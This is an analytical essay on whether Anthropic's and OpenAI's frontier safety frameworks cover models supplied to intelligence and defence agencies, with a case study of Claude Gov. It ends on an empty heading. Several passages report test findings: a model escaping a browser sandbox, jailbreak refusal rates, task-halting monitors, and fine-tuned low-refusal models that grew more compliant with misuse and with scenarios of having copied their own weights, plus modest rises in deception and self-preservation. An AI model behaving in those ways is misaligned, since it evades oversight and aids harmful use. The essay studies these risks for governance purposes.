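# Whether Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Apply to Government and National-Security Deployments

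## Safety frameworks and the ways governments obtain frontier models

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models states which model abilities it considers dangerous, what protections those abilities require, and how it will decide whether to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. All three also supply models to governments, and their customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies. In 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements with all three companies and a fourth developer, xAI. Whether a framework binds its developer when the customer is a state depends on the wording of particular texts. Interpreting them requires some knowledge of how frameworks work, how models reach government users, and which other rules cover the same use.

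### How a framework works

The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, applies the safeguards the framework requires for that ability, and then decides whether to deploy. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which those safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a model needs safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to harm on that scale and needs safeguards during development.

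GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition.

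In later testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

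The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a misaligned model, meaning one that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also ran separate classifiers to detect abuse and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. To guard against misalignment, it added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. During development, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and held back its largest run until 28 August.

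Under the framework, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI released Astra with a *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had promised to bring in government agencies and outside organisations for testing, but OpenAI itself had set the threshold, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The 2025 text contained no standard for Critical safeguards and called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified one. OpenAI worked out its new requirements while some training was on hold, but smaller-scale work continued.

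Anthropic follows the same steps but specifies less in advance. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced abilities, the company has dropped specific lists of controls, which it found too rigid, and instead looks for a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy.

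### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of capability, matched each to a set of protections, and committed the company to pause if the protections were not ready in time. No company had issued a framework of this kind before, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its own framework, which it called "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023).

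Governments made the practice an international expectation five months later. On 21 May 2024, in connection with an AI summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to name thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep it below the thresholds. The UK government's landing page for the commitments (2024) records that more organisations joined later.

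By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks after Anthropic. They also trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act to the same idea.

### What "voluntary" means in practice

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach as long as they explain the change publicly. Anthropic likewise describes its policy as a "voluntary framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists provisions for updating the policy among the features that developers' frameworks share.

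Developers use that freedom often. The policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 was Anthropic's ninth version in under three years and its fifth that year. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give the public advance notice. Some changes are small. Anthropic (2026) reports that after its first year under the policy, it found it had finished a round of tests three days late. It lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. But Anthropic has also changed the policy's core. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.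 The February 2026 rewrite removed that language.

OpenAI's framework is also unsettled. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI can also lower its safeguards without amending the framework if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

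Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They still came to accept the 2026 rewrite, because they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it would not keep. That view is reasonable for the policy as a whole, but it is awkward for a government deployment. The developer can use its own procedure to withdraw a clause that covers the deployment today, perhaps while negotiating with that customer.

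### Four ways a government gets a model

The simplest way for a government to obtain a frontier model is to use the public product. A civil servant opens a chatbot, or an agency's software calls the model through the developer's API. The model is the same one every business customer gets, and it runs on infrastructure with the developer's usual safeguards.

A government cloud is a separate set of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs to public-sector security standards. The model may be identical to the commercial one, but the agency uses it through the cloud company rather than directly through the developer, and may insist that its prompts stay inside the government environment. Someone must therefore decide which of the developer's monitoring tools will run there.

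For some agencies, the developer trains or configures a government version of its model (Anthropic's Claude Gov is the best-known case) and installs it on a classified network cut off from the public internet. Both the model and its environment then differ from what the developer sells to other customers. An unmodified commercial model can also run on a classified network, in which case only the environment differs.

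Finally, an agency can hold the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own hardware. It may download public weights without contacting the developer, or receive private weights under an agreement. Either way, the developer cannot switch off the agency's copy, and the agency has the technical means to run the model unobserved and to retrain it, including to remove its refusals.

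The Astra case shows why it matters how a government obtains a model. Astra's tendency to refuse is in its weights, so every copy of the model has it. The classifiers, the stricter treatment of risky accounts and the monitoring that halts a task are part of the service around the model. On a network that the developer cannot reach, they work only if someone installs and operates them there. A pre-release test result is therefore more likely to apply to a government installation than a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

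### Four kinds of rule

Four sets of rules may govern what a government does with a model: the developer's safety framework, its usage policy (which lists what customers may and may not do), its contract with the agency, and statute.

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer's own officers and board, unless a law makes the promises binding |
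| Usage policy | The developer, which can also grant one customer an exception | The developer, by blocking requests or ending access |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Either party, through the contract's remedies and the courts |
| Statute | The legislature | Regulators and courts, within the powers the law gives them |

A safety framework covers what the developer tests, protects and releases, and the government agency using the model is not a party to it. A usage policy covers the customer's conduct, but it binds an agency only to the extent that the agency has accepted it, normally through a contract. The contract can also modify the policy, and outsiders may never see its terms. If a cloud company or defence contractor resells the model, the developer may have no direct contract with the agency.

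The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company should notice during this review if a defence contract calls for something the policy rules out. The review is internal, and the policy gives outsiders no right to see its result.

Developers deliberately keep legal compliance separate from their voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under Californian and European law, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those obligations. So a voluntary framework may cover a deployment that a law does not, or the reverse.

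### Applying, exempting and saying nothing

Each of these texts may apply to a model that a developer supplies to a government, exempt it, or be silent. A text applies if it names government customers or uses words general enough to include them. It exempts the model if it expressly removes government, military or intelligence use from its scope, as a national-security exclusion in a law does. It is silent if none of its provisions deal with government customers and its general wording leaves it unclear whether they are covered.

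The Seoul commitments do not specify whether they apply to models deployed for governments. Under the commitments, governments advise on thresholds, companies consider their views on evaluation, and they receive information too sensitive to publish, but they are not mentioned as buyers. The companies also promised to consider the context in which they deploy a model. That would include a defence ministry's network, but the promise does not settle whether the commitments as a whole apply there.

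A safety framework may mention government use without making clear whether its safeguards apply there. Anthropic's 2026 policy, for example, refers to AI systems "deployed within government" as a setting where sabotage by a misaligned model might one day become a concern. The passage does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards for government use or exempt the company from providing them.

A framework's silence about government use differs from a written exemption, even though a developer could behave identically under both. The drafters of an exemption must choose which agencies or purposes it covers, critics can quote it, and the rule still applies to everything else. Where a framework is silent, its general wording still applies and somebody has to interpret it. At Anthropic that is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include judgement calls on what the policy means. At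 OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Either could interpret the same sentence one way for a hospital and another way for an intelligence agency, without any amendment appearing in the published changelog. An employee who thought the interpretation wrong could report it as possible noncompliance and argue from the general wording, which would not be possible under a written exemption.

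## Whether a government release counts as a covered deployment

Each framework has a scope clause that defines which models or releases its rules cover. One hard case is enough to compare these clauses. Suppose a developer supplies a model to only one customer, an intelligence agency. The model runs on a classified network, only the agency's analysts use it, and it is at least as capable as the developer's best public product.

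Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy covered models released only to a government. Since then, the company's main reporting duty seems not to cover them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, on the most natural interpretation. The difference arises largely because Anthropic now reports on models it has deployed "publicly", while OpenAI's rules concern models it deploys "externally". Neither company has written an exemption for governments.

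### Anthropic until February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 14 May 2025 to 24 February 2026, required "all of our models" to meet at least ASL-2, the baseline AI Safety Level. These levels are numbered sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. The policy made no exception for particular customers or networks.

Each level had a security standard, to protect the model weights from theft, and a deployment standard, to keep the model's use safe. The deployment standard covered internal users, meaning Anthropic's employees, and external users, whom Anthropic described as "our users and customers". An agency that buys a model is a customer, so under the ordinary meaning of these words, the standard covered the agency's model.

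One remaining gap was that Anthropic never defined "deployment". The policy's glossary has twelve entries, but none for that word. Someone could therefore have argued that a private delivery to one agency is not a deployment because only a general release counts.

Other passages make this argument hard to defend. In a footnote about publishing test results, Anthropic said that if it kept a model from the public but went ahead with "limited deployments", it expected to share the evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them. Anthropic therefore still counted a limited release as a deployment, and the limit changed who would see the results but not which safety standards applied.

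The policy also restricted storage. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the stricter ASL-3 protections were in place. A developer has to store a model before delivering it, so even if delivery to an agency did not count as deployment, the rule applied for as long as Anthropic kept a copy of the weights.

The most useful passage for this case covers what Anthropic called third-party environments. For a model that needed ASL-3 protections, the company had to document how it would meet the criteria even if the model ran in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic may well have had cloud companies in mind, but the description also fits an agency's classified network. The requirement applied to both the deployment standard and the security standard, so Anthropic would have had to explain how it would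 prevent misuse and theft of the weights on that network.

Version 2.2 applied to the agency's model but gave Anthropic some freedom over how to meet its requirements, so the model did not need every safeguard of the public product. One ASL-3 criterion called for tests in which experts try to extract dangerous help from "generally accessible systems", and a classified system is not one. Anthropic could also give vetted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls offered equivalent assurance.

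### Public and internal models since February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a rewrite dated 24 February 2026, dropped the general rule that every model must meet a numbered standard. Much of the policy now relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In them, the company describes what its models can do, how it protects them, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

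Under version 3.0, each report had to cover all of Anthropic's "publicly deployed models", plus any internally deployed models that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, keeps this division but specifies more precisely which internal models count. Anthropic must include an internal model if it has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. It must always include a model that it is deploying internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

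The agency's model seems to be neither publicly nor internally deployed. The public cannot use it, and its existence may be secret. It is not internally deployed in the usual sense because its users work for a government. The 2026 versions do not define internal deployment, but in version 2.2 Anthropic equated internal users with its own employees.

Even if "internally" could be stretched to mean every use that is not public, the clause would cover the agency's model only if it raised the risks from misalignment or automated research well above what Anthropic had already reported. Unusual skill at planning cyberattacks or designing chemical weapons would not by itself qualify a model.

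Anthropic could have to report on the model because of how the company itself used it before delivery. If staff had used it for large-scale autonomous research, for example, Anthropic would have to report on it as an internal model. An agency's later use of the model would not by itself create this duty.

Anthropic must also publish an analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the kinds described above. These requirements again distinguish only public from internal models, so delivering a model to an agency does not by itself trigger either one.

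The narrower meaning of "publicly" is the more natural one, because the broader meaning would have the word describe a release that the public may not even know about. Anthropic had also recognised limited deployments in version 2.2 as something between public release and internal use. It is still reasonable to argue that Anthropic meant its two groups to cover every model in use, with "publicly" as a loose word for "outside the company". The pairing with "internally" gives that argument some support, and it would be strange to design a report on the company's overall risk that left out some of the models in use.

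The answer matters because much of the policy is carried out through the Risk Report. For each model in scope, Anthropic must report test results and other evidence about the model's behaviour, describe its protections and how well they work, assess the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for an outside review. Anthropic has no duty to document any of this for a model outside the scope clause. It may include such a model voluntarily, but under the policy, doing so does not expand its commitments.

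An agency might instead receive the same model that the public uses, installed on its own network. Anthropic must report on that model because it is publicly deployed. However, version 3.4 has no counterpart to the old requirement on third-party environments. Anthropic has to describe the mitigations it has implemented for each model, but the clause doesn't require it to cover every place where the model runs. A thorough report on the model could therefore describe the protections of the commercial service and include little about those on a classified network.

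Nothing in the wording suggests that Anthropic narrowed the clause to benefit government customers. The clause would also leave out a model built for one bank and sold to nobody else, so the gap is better classed as silence than as an exemption. The policy's changelog does not settle the matter, because its entry for version 3.0 records only a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement for the details.

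### Evidence that Anthropic's policy still reaches the agency's model

The best textual argument for coverage comes from the opening of the scope clause in version 3.4, under which a Risk Report covers the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions". Supplying a model to an intelligence agency is an action. The phrase is missing from the clause in version 3.0, so adding it might look like a deliberate expansion of scope.

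The changelog suggests a more ordinary explanation. Anthropic changed the clause so that each report would describe the company as of a fixed date, up to 30 days before publication, and staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. The sentence after "models and actions" still lists public models and certain internal ones, and the policy's detailed requirements apply to the models on that list. Anthropic probably did not add a whole class of models through a general phrase in an amendment about dates.

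Every report must assess overall risk and include any other considerations material to the analysis. If a model used by an agency added substantially to that risk, Anthropic could hardly leave it out and still give the "direct, candid" account it promises. The company also lists national-security restrictions among its reasons for redacting a report, which suggests that it expects some reports to contain restricted material. These provisions support at least mentioning the agency's model, but they do not oblige Anthropic to test and analyse it as it would a public one.

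The Responsible Scaling Officer's review of major contracts is stronger evidence that the policy matters to private deals, because there would be little reason to check partnership contracts against a policy that concerned only products on public sale. In version 2.2, Anthropic equated major contracts with deployment partnerships. Version 3.4 gives such partnerships only as an example, so the review now covers other major contracts too. An agreement to supply an intelligence agency would be an obvious candidate for review.

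But the officer checks only whether a contract is consistent with what the policy requires. If the policy does not require Anthropic to produce a Risk Report on the agency's model, a contract that makes no provision for one passes the review. The officer could object to a term, such as a ban on reporting the risks of a public model, that conflicts with a duty Anthropic has anyway. The review is therefore a real check on some government contracts, but it cannot fill the gap in the scope clause. The officer's duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions cannot fill it either, because the policy does not specify which decisions are relevant.

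Anthropic's promise to maintain protections against help with chemical and biological weapons is broader. It covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. This test depends on a system's abilities, not on who can buy it. If Anthropic's best public model is capable enough to need the protections, the agency's model is too.

The promise, however, appears in a table column for the company's own plans. Anthropic explains in a footnote that this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and should not be taken to indicate "any separate or additional plans". Someone who wanted to hold the company to the promise in the agency's case would have to find the underlying commitment in another section or a related document and check its scope. The protections also include access controls that exempt trusted users from the classifiers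 used to block dangerous exchanges.

Under these provisions, Anthropic's policy at least partly covers a government contract. An officer has to review the contract, and some protections probably depend on the model's abilities regardless of where it is deployed. But the policy no longer clearly requires a documented judgement that the particular release is safe enough.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

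OpenAI's framework starts from the deployment rather than the model. It covers "any new or updated deployment" if the model could plausibly cross one of the thresholds and OpenAI has not already dealt with the resulting risks in a Safeguards Report. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, identifies the protections against each, and assesses the remaining risk.

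The framework's examples of covered deployments include every frontier model that OpenAI plans "to deploy externally". A new frontier model made for an intelligence agency fits this example because the agency is outside the company. A secret release can still be external. OpenAI doesn't define "externally" in a glossary, but the word is much less ambiguous than "publicly".

OpenAI uses the same word in its rule that a model at the High threshold in biology and chemistry must have safeguards against misuse "before external deployment", and it has a similar rule for cybersecurity. If the agency's model were at that level, OpenAI would have to put safeguards in place before handing it over. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again separated internal from external use, setting out the company's protections under research, internal deployment and external deployment. Only external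 deployment fits a model that an agency's analysts use in their work.

The case is harder if the agency receives a model that OpenAI has already released to the public. If the model is at the High level, it will already have a Safeguards Report, and OpenAI could argue that it has dealt with the risks. Whether that is right depends on whether the government release fits another of the framework's examples, a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples of such changes are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features.

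A move to a classified network can have a similar effect, though it is not among these instances. If the report for the public product relied on classifiers and account checks that do not operate on the agency's network, OpenAI would need a new assessment. The company could more plausibly keep using the old report if it installed equivalent systems there and had people cleared to run them.

OpenAI expects that sort of reuse to be common, with most deployments needing few safeguards beyond those already in place for earlier ones. This is sensible when one commercial release resembles the last. But the decision to reuse a report for a classified release would rest on technical facts that hardly anyone outside the project could check.

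An agency's model may also fall outside the framework because it is not capable enough. A small system that sorts documents, for example, has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The same limit applies to commercial products, and OpenAI cannot rely on it here because the model matches its best public one.

A government release could be covered and yet get lighter protections than the public product. OpenAI chooses safeguards by considering the ways severe harm could come about "in the proposed deployment", and it accepts the trustworthiness of users as one possible argument for safety. It would still have to justify the lighter protections in a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group assesses. Anthropic no longer clearly requires that step for a model that only an agency has.

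### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document, requires risk assessments for covered models that OpenAI has "deployed externally". It also requires them for some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The framework has no clause on government customers. Under the ordinary meaning of "externally", the agency's model is again within scope.

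OpenAI's compliance document, though, also limits coverage to models that meet a legal definition, either as frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or as general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. If one of those laws excludes military or intelligence use, OpenAI could argue that its document does too, although the document itself contains no such exclusion.

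The legal definitions also depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. OpenAI notes that the Preparedness Framework has no such condition. A compact model trained for one intelligence task might therefore fall outside the compliance document but still be covered by the Preparedness Framework, if it had a plausible chance of reaching one of that framework's thresholds.

The compliance document covers a broader set of risks than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar for severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves political manipulation to other policies. This difference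 could matter in practice because an intelligence agency might have an interest in some of these activities. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after deployment, which is difficult on a classified network.

Even if a law excludes the agency's model and OpenAI's compliance document follows that law, the Preparedness Framework still applies. When OpenAI published the compliance document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

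### The unfinished rewrite at OpenAI

This analysis relies on the April 2025 text, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026. OpenAI's 1 September announcement about Astra still linked the framework's name to the 2025 update. The company does not appear to have published a new version since, so the 2025 scope clause is the one to apply.

The changes that Axios described alongside the rewrite concern development. OpenAI was adding monitoring, introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier, and requiring stronger protections when it scales up the later stages of training. None of these would change how OpenAI's framework applies to a government customer. But if a new scope clause only replaced "externally" with "publicly" and dropped the general reference to new or updated deployments, it would open the same gap that Anthropic's rewrite opened.

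### Who decides a doubtful case

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on scope but only advises leadership on safeguards. The group could therefore rule that the agency's model needs a full assessment, and leadership could then reject its advice on which protections to require. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information, which would probably apply to a classified contract.

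Anthropic's process for resolving ambiguities in its policy has become looser. Under version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settled any unintended ambiguity, and Anthropic aimed to clarify the point in the next policy update. A ruling on whether a limited deployment counted as covered would therefore probably have appeared in the public text eventually. Version 3.4 does not include that aim.

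There are some checks on the officer. Staff can report suspected noncompliance to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and there must be a way for reports about the officer's own conduct to reach a board member. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These checks work best when the company's conduct can be compared with a clear duty. If the officer has decided in good faith that the agency's model is outside the Risk Report, a reviewer may find no breach of procedure.

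OpenAI names nobody to decide unclear questions about the scope of its compliance document. Its legal department oversees updates, and the company conducts ongoing legal and compliance reviews. That fits a document whose scope depends on statutes, because a regulator or a court may make the final decision about what the statutes mean.

### The scope clauses compared

The table applies each text to the model that only an intelligence agency can use. The verdicts do not apply to Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, whose frameworks each have to be judged on their own wording.

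| Developer | Version and date | Wording of scope | Mention of government | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, 14 May 2025 | "All of our models"; external users are "our users and customers" | A US government body is to be told of models that need more than baseline protection | Applies |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports on "publicly deployed models" and some internal ones | Sabotage by AI systems within government as a possible later concern | Silent |
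| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Risks of "models and actions", then the same division into public and some internal models | As in 3.0; national-security restrictions are also a ground for redaction | Silent; the Risk Report duty probably does not extend to the model |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | "Any new or updated deployment" that could reach a threshold without an existing report on the risks | US government as a source of advice, especially on nuclear risks | Applies |
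| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Covered models "deployed externally", and some internal ones | Government agencies as sources of advice and as regulators | Applies if the model meets the legal definitions |

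## Models modified for government, and the example of Claude Gov

An intelligence agency may want a model that behaves differently from the commercial version, often because that version refuses too much of the agency's work. The developer can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each framework defines what triggers a new assessment, and most triggers are gains in capability. Fine-tuning for an agency may mainly change what the model agrees to do, so a government version can lose some of its protections without triggering an assessment.

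### Triggers for a new assessment

Until February 2026, Anthropic ran its full set of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model could meet this condition by improving on automated tests in dangerous fields as much as it would with a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. A model could also meet it by accumulating six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better metric. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

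Light fine-tuning for an agency would rarely reach the fourfold threshold. The six-month rule might cover it, but each full assessment of a commercial model would presumably restart the six-month period. Anthropic left small modifications out because its full assessment already had to allow for someone altering the model with the company's own fine-tuning products, or stealing and retraining it, in the months after testing.

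Version 3.4 contains neither the fourfold measure nor the six-month rule. The closest replacement requires Anthropic to publish an analysis between Risk Reports for a "significantly more capable" public model, a phrase Anthropic does not quantify. Even if a fine-tuned copy reserved for agencies counted as public, it could meet this test only if the fine-tuning itself made it significantly more capable.

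Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under the company's rewritten policy, lists more specific conditions. It argues that Claude is unlikely to sabotage the organisations using it, but names circumstances in which that argument might not hold for a later model. One is a fivefold increase in the amount of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Another is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions.

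The condition about government reliance depends on how a model is used, so it could apply even if the model's abilities had not changed. However, Anthropic does not monitor how agencies use Claude Gov, so evidence of that use would have to come from elsewhere, such as the agencies or the press.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment of an incremental update if the model's capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. Under a footnote, models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils (trains to imitate a larger model) from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

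This presumption is reasonable when the fine-tuning only reduces refusals. If the original model could not give dangerous help even with its refusals removed, a version that refuses less cannot either. The presumption is weaker when fine-tuning teaches the model new skills, because the company looks for a gain only if somebody already suspects one.

OpenAI makes no such presumption for a model at the High level or above. Instead, it considers whether the existing Capabilities Report, which records the test results, and the existing Safeguards Report still apply. A "significant change in the deployment conditions" can make either report out of date.

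### What Claude Gov is

Anthropic introduced Claude Gov on 5 June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). US agencies could already use ordinary versions of Claude, including Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon hosted for government customers (Nextgov/FCW, *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Anthropic had also partnered with the data-analysis company Palantir, which built Claude into defence work on classified networks.

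Claude Gov differed from these because Anthropic had customised the models themselves. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic said the models would better understand intelligence and defence documents, be more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It also said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic limited access to people working in classified environments, and agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models when it announced them.

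By February 2026, the main Claude Gov model was a lightly fine-tuned version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic offered it on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. The company was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold clearances at these levels.

Sonnet 4.5 was by then a legacy model, and no version of Claude Gov was built on a more capable model. Anthropic's best commercial model was Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Gov users therefore had a model that refused less than the public version but was less capable than the best model on general sale.

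In March 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over permitted uses and turned to OpenAI for replacements, according to the University of Oxford. It is unclear how many agencies still use Claude Gov.

### The claim of equal testing

When Anthropic launched Claude Gov, it wrote that the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the announcement included no results. The Risk Report, published eight months later, let outsiders partly assess this claim and suggests it should be read narrowly.

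Anthropic said in the report that it had not previously published alignment results for the Sonnet 4.5 version. In an inventory of its models, it listed the alignment of the other Claude Gov versions as "unknown" and the capabilities of Claude Gov as "presumably similar" to those of the base models. The word "presumably" suggests Anthropic inferred the capabilities instead of measuring them again, even though it had advertised improvements in areas such as cybersecurity data. The 2025 claim could still be accurate if the original testing concerned misuse rather than alignment, or if it covered only the versions available at launch. But the claim does not establish that every Claude Gov model received the full alignment assessment given to a major commercial model.

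Anthropic ran an automated audit of the Sonnet 4.5 version, in which one AI model investigates how the target model behaves in simulated situations. Because of infrastructure limitations, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler set-up than in its latest commercial assessments, but it believed this was not importantly less capable for a model of this kind. It did not repeat its other work, such as on behaviour during training and the model's internal states, arguing that a lightly fine-tuned model would probably resemble its base model in these respects.

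The audit showed little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage. Scores on many measures of character fell slightly but stayed within the range of earlier models. Remarks that it might be in a test also appeared less often in the model's output. Anthropic concluded that it had no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

The results on misuse were less reassuring. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks normally considered misuse, in some cases where Anthropic had not intended to reduce refusals. The company thought the tendency to refuse less might have generalised. It acknowledged that this could matter for misuse but set it aside in an assessment about sabotage.

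That side effect is a strong reason to test a modified model separately. The change was wider than the limited one Anthropic intended, and tests of the original Sonnet 4.5 could not have revealed this.

Anthropic found related effects in a version of Opus 4.6 that it had trained to refuse less for use in its capability tests. When this version graded other models, it was much more permissive about their cooperation with harmful requests. It also cooperated significantly more with instructions describing it as having already copied its weights out of the company's control. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but remained within the very low range of recent models. The effects may differ in size in Claude Gov, which serves a different purpose, but they are further evidence that training a model to refuse less can affect its other behaviour.

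### What remains unpublished

Anthropic publishes a system card, a detailed account of tests and results, with its commercial models, but does not appear to have published one for Claude Gov. Version 2.2 of its policy called for such documents only for "significant new models", so Anthropic could decide that a fine-tuned version did not qualify. It does not appear to have published a separate safeguards report for Claude Gov either. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, its Risk Reports have generally contained that material.

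The February report gives no refusal rates or audit scores for Claude Gov. Anthropic does not identify the tasks on which the model became more compliant than intended, and it removed some material about the model to protect intellectual property. Readers therefore learn that cooperation with apparent misuse rose significantly, but not by how much.

Claude Gov also shows that a model's safety level can be a poor guide to the protections in use. Anthropic gives a derivative the same level as its base model, so the version of Claude Gov based on Sonnet 4.5 is at ASL-3, the stricter of the two levels in use at the time. But Anthropic does not require for Claude Gov the classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical exchanges for most users of its ASL-3 models, and relies instead on security clearances and the government's controls over the network.

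Even so, Anthropic disclosed more than the scope clause of its policy clearly required. It wrote that its assessment considered all its models, and that every model in the report was "governed under RSP v3" (the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy). This is good evidence that the company regarded Claude Gov as subject to the policy in February 2026. But Anthropic may have included Claude Gov voluntarily, so later reports might not cover new government versions in the same way.

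### Claude's constitution and specialised models

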